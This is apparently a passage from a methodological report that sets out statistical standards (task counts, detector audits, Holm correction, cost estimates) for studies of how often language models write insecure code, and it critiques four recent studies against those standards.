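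*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) checked 72 papers on language models and security, including four on secure code generation, for nine common mistakes. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the mistakes they made. The nine include letting test data leak into training and failing to record the exact model version, but none concerns chance error.

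Software engineers have written more about statistics. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) separates what researchers "must" do from what they "should" do. Researchers must justify their benchmarks and metrics, and the fact that others used them is not enough. They should, but don't have to, repeat experiments, justify the number of repeats and use tests such as McNemar's.

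Baltes and colleagues also set thresholds for agreement between human reviewers, using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. An alpha of 0.8 counts as reliable, and data with an alpha below 0.667 should be discarded. The two experts who labelled 50 RiskyPy programs for Lunghi and colleagues had an alpha of about 0.32.

Miller gives the most complete statistical advice, including clustered errors, paired comparisons and a formula for planning the number of questions. In one example, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions, so Miller suggests that new tests have at least 1,000 questions. Neither Miller nor the statistical recommendations of Baltes and colleagues mention correcting for multiple comparisons.

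Governments have begun to publish advice too. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sets out draft voluntary practices for choosing tests, running them and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, built on that draft in *Best Practice* (2026). It recommends a power analysis, several trials per question, an estimate of uncertainty and complete logs, and it calls preregistration best practice. It does not cover the interpretation of results or "propensity" tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Tests of how often a model writes insecure code without being asked to are propensity tests, so the advice applies to them only by analogy.

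The guidance consistently recommends defining the quantity of interest and checking model judges against a more reliable standard, but it differs on how to combine detectors. For high-stakes cases, Tessa and colleagues suggest accepting a program only if every detector passes it, although each added detector increases the number of secure programs rejected. NAAIMES mentions prediction-powered inference, which uses human labels to correct the detector's errors.

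The guidance also differs on whether to keep test questions private. NAAIMES notes that privacy makes models less likely to have trained on the questions, while Baltes and colleagues want other researchers to be able to repeat a study. A team can partly meet both aims by publishing most of its tasks and keeping the rest private.

### A minimum for each kind of claim

The numbers in this table are judgments. They assume that results vary between tasks and between repeated programs as much as they did in the 2021 Copilot experiment. A team with pilot data from its own tasks should recalculate them.

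| | Absolute rate | Ranking of models | Effect of a condition | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimand and weights | A named body of code or requests, with tasks drawn from it at random | Same tasks and weights for every model | Same model, tasks and weights, with one thing changed | Same tasks, weights and rule for choosing models each time |
| Tasks | 200 | 100, or more if the power calculation requires it | As for a ranking | As for a ranking |
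| Programs per task | 3 | 5 from each model | 5 in each condition | 5 in each period |
| Detector audit | 200 hand labels, including unflagged programs | 200 for each model named in the claim | 200 for each condition, and a detector that the method did not use | 200 for each period, with old and new programs mixed |
| Broken code | Separate counts of secure, insecure, broken and missing programs | The same counts, ranked by functional-and-secure rate | The same counts in each condition | The same counts in each period |
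| 95% interval | Clustered by task, with audit error included | The same, for each paired difference | The same, for each paired difference | The same, with old programs rescored by the new detector |
| Test and correction | No test needed | Holm, across all pairs examined | Holm, across all conditions and models examined | Holm, across all models and periods examined |
| Released data | Prompts, programs, labels, verdict on each program, versions, dates and settings | The same | The same | The same, kept from every period |

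For an absolute rate, 200 tasks with three programs each give a margin of error of about ±5 percentage points, before audit error. If the tasks were chosen because they are risky, adding more does not remove the resulting bias.

A study comparing models on 100 tasks, with five programs per task, can detect a difference of about 11 points 80% of the time if its vulnerability detector is perfect. With fewer tasks, it can't reliably detect most of the differences between leading models.

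A comparison needs at least five programs per task before randomness in generation stops being the main source of error. With one program per task, this randomness contributes more than four times as much variance as differences between tasks, but with five it contributes slightly less than they do.

Hand-labeling 200 randomly chosen programs per model estimates the model's vulnerability rate to within about ±7 percentage points, even if the detector's flags carry no information. At least two people should label the programs, without knowing which model wrote them. Auditing a ranking of 18 models this way would mean labeling 3,600 programs, so a team might audit only the two or three models it wants to name and list the others as unaudited.

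Releasing the verdict on each program lets readers pair the results by task, apply their own weights and choose another denominator, none of which is possible with published averages alone.

The full claim requires everything in the table, plus a dated plan that names the main comparison before the team generates any code. A team that can't meet one of these requirements can still make a narrower claim. Without an audit, it can report that Semgrep flagged more of model A's programs than of model B's. With only 40 tasks, it can report the result for those 40 tasks.

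Other precautions are desirable because they let a team claim more. Hostile prompts are necessary only if the claim is about attackers. Including an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, lets others rerun part of the study after a commercial model is no longer available. Testing several versions of the instructions shows whether the result depends on one of them. This last precaution deserves priority because reported standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, according to a finding by Messing cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

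### A full design for comparing two models

Suppose a company uses model A to write web services and is considering switching to model B. Switching would require a new contract and retraining its programmers, so the company would do it only if B's functional-and-secure rate were at least 10 percentage points higher than A's. It picks 12 weaknesses that matter in its services and gives them equal weight.

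Miller's formula gives the number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ:

*n* = 7.85 × (ω² + σ²(A)/*K* + σ²(B)/*K*) / δ²

Here *K* is the number of programs per task from each model, and σ² is the average variance between programs that one model writes for the same task. The remaining term, ω², is the variance between tasks in the true difference between the models. In the Copilot data, σ² was about 0.170 and the variance between tasks about 0.078. If the two models' rates on each task have a correlation of 0.5, ω² is 2 × 0.078 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.078. For a difference of 10 points, the formula gives:

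| Programs per task from each model | Tasks | Programs in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 328 | 656 |
| 5 | 115 | 1,150 |
| 10 | 88 | 1,760 |

The company chooses five programs per task, because a task costs far more than a program. It writes five versions of the general instructions and uses each version once per task.

The 115 tasks would be enough if the detector were perfect. The company's detector is a set of security tests that attack each program, and the company expects these tests to miss some flaws. It therefore plans to label 200 working programs from each model by hand, 150 that passed the security tests and 50 that failed.

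To estimate the audit's error, the company assumes that 80% of programs work and that 30% of those fail a security test. It also assumes that 95% of the failures are real flaws and that 10% of the programs that pass still have the target weakness. Under these assumptions, the audit adds a standard error of 2.2 points to the difference between the models. With 115 tasks, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. With 204 tasks, 17 for each weakness, the combined standard error is 3.5 points and the detectable difference is just under 10 points.

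Before the main study, the company runs a pilot on 24 other tasks, two for each weakness. If the variances are larger than in the Copilot data, it adds tasks. It also confirms that the security tests reject a deliberately flawed solution to every task and accept a sound one.

The company then writes and dates its plan, which contains these rules:

- The main result is the difference in functional-and-secure rate between the two models, with every task weighted equally.
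- Refusals, empty answers and programs that fail a functional test count as failures and also appear separately.
- Two reviewers label each sampled program for the target weakness, without seeing the model's name or the test result. A third settles disagreements. If alpha is below 0.667, the company reports the result under each reviewer's labels and makes no single claim.
- The 95% interval comes from a bootstrap that redraws whole tasks within each weakness and repeats the audit correction each time.
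- The main comparison needs no correction. Holm's method applies to the 12 comparisons for single weaknesses, which can reveal only very large differences because each has 17 tasks.
- The company may remove a task if its tests prove faulty, but must decide this before seeing which model benefits. It also reports the result with the task included.

After the reviewers have finished, the company generates a second set of programs from both models and runs the same tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* similarly compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. For each model, the results from the two sets should agree to within about 3.6 points. A larger gap suggests that the provider has changed the model or that the test setup has changed. Rerunning the tests on the saved programs would show which.

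The company can write its possible conclusions in advance (the results are invented):

| Result | What the company can publish |
|---|---|
| B ahead by 12 points (95% interval 5 to 19) | "On 204 web-service tasks covering 12 weaknesses, model B wrote working code without the target weakness more often than model A, by 12 points (5 to 19)." |
| B ahead by 2 points (90% interval −4 to 8) | "On these tasks, the models' functional-and-secure rates were equivalent within our margin of 10 points." |
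| B ahead by 5.5 points (95% interval −1 to 12) | "We could not determine whether the models differ by an amount that matters to us. Model A may be 1 point better, or model B 12 points better." |
| Model A's second set scores 9 points lower | "Model A's results changed during the study, so our comparison applies only to the programs generated on 2 March." |

The second conclusion uses a 90% interval because it comes from an equivalence test. If the models are truly equal, the study has just under an 80% chance of reaching that conclusion.

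### Labor and computing

Writing the tasks takes most of the time. Each task needs a description, functional tests, security tests and two reference solutions. The estimates below assume four hours to write a new task or 30 minutes to check an existing one, and ten minutes for a reviewer to label a program. They also assume that reviewers disagree on one program in ten.

| Work | Hours with new tasks | Hours with existing tasks |
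|---|---|---|
| Prepare 228 tasks, including the pilot | 912 | 114 |
| Label 400 programs, two reviewers each | 133 | 133 |
| Settle 40 disagreements, 15 minutes each | 10 | 10 |
| Plan, run and analyse the study | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 1,135 | 337 |

At $80 an hour, the study costs about $91,000 with new tasks and $27,000 with existing ones. CodeSecEval alone has 180 Python tasks with tests and reference solutions, but newer models may have been trained on them.

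Generating the 4,320 programs for the pilot and both sets would be cheap. In the tests by Lunghi and colleagues, an unguided program took between 125 and 799 output tokens on average, depending on the model and benchmark, so 4,320 programs would need at most about 3.5 million tokens. Cankurt's six-model test cost less than 2 cents per program, and at that rate 4,320 programs would cost about $80. A model that reasons at length might cost ten times as much, and a coding agent that works through a whole project could cost far more.

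### Four recent studies against the table

Lunghi and colleagues, who tested whether analyzer alerts help models write safer code, come closest to meeting the standard for claims about a condition's effect. They gave every method the same tasks, required programs to be both functional and secure, and judged security with detectors they had not used to guide code generation. They used McNemar's test with Holm's correction, and released the programs, human labels and scripts. They froze the set of 225 Semgrep rules so that an update could not change the results.

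The study does not meet the standards for sample size and reporting uncertainty. It includes no confidence intervals or power analysis. Its three benchmarks have between 73 and 140 tasks each, and its audit covers 50 programs in total.

Its significance test also treats three runs of the same task as independent, although the researchers acknowledge that they are not. If all three runs of a task always gave the same verdict, a reported p-value of 0.01 should have been about 0.14. This matters for the two analyzer-guided gains that the model judge confirmed, because both come from a model with three runs.

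Tessa and colleagues handled broken code well in their audit of SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec. They counted missing and broken programs in the denominator, and showed each detector's verdicts beside the results of tests that ran the code. The gap between CodeQL's verdicts and the test results is too large to be due to chance.

The smaller differences between methods are less certain, because the paper gives no confidence intervals or statistical tests. SVEN and SafeCoder generated code at a temperature of 0.4, and their output repeated exactly only because the researchers fixed the seed, the number that starts the random choices. Another seed would have given different programs, although the paper describes both methods as deterministic, with "zero variance" between runs.

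SVEN's functional-and-secure rate was 2.8 percentage points higher than SafeCoder's across 67 tasks with ten programs each. If programs from the same task were as similar as they were in the Copilot data, the margin of error on that difference would be about ±4.3 points, and the data would be compatible with no difference between the two methods.

Cankurt ranked six models on the same 89 tasks, as the standards require, and published the classification of every finding. However, the ranking used too few tasks and programs to meet the standards, and the manual review left out unflagged programs. The ranking supports a claim about confirmed findings on those 89 tasks, but not the claim that the choice of model affects security.

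Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran tested whether naming an industry in the prompt changes the code. They were the most open about their choices, publishing several analyses side by side and reporting the smallest effect their test could detect. The weak point of their study is that it used only nine tasks.

None of the four studies makes a claim about a trend. Veracode's series could meet much of the standard for such a claim if the company published each model's results by task and rescored its old programs whenever its analyzer changed.

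### Cost, changing models and large effects

The objection that the standard demands too much is serious, since few volunteers or students can spend 337 hours on a comparison. But much of the standard, including pairing, clustering and Holm's correction, needs only the results that a team already has. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that applies such methods to language-model tests, and notes that every routine in it is decades old.

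NAAIMES does not address what a team with little money should do first. Checking some of the programs the detector did not flag is a better use of limited time than adding tasks, because readers can see the wide uncertainty interval that results from too few tasks, but a detector whose accuracy differs between models can reverse a ranking without any visible sign.

A model change during a study matters mainly if it happens in the few hours when the models are writing code. The team writes its tasks before then and labels saved programs afterwards. When a new model appears, the team can reuse the same tasks, and an audit of 200 programs takes two reviewers about 70 hours.

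A security claim has to name the model version tested. Evertz and colleagues ask for an exact version identifier or access date because one model name can cover several internal versions. NAAIMES adds that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

Saving the programs also matters because others often can't generate them again. Baltes and colleagues cite a review of 85 software-engineering papers, 18 of which used OpenAI models and supplied their materials. Only five of the 18 had materials complete enough to run, and none of those five papers' results could be fully reproduced.

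The last objection, that large effects need no careful statistics, is partly right. By Miller's formula and the variances used above, 13 tasks with five programs each are enough to detect a 30-point difference, but they would still be a narrow basis for a claim about code in general.

A large difference in measured security can come from the detector. In the study by Lunghi and colleagues, an average gain of 30 points almost vanished when a model judge replaced the analyzers, and more tasks would not have removed that bias. A team that expects a large effect can use fewer tasks, but it still needs to audit the detector.
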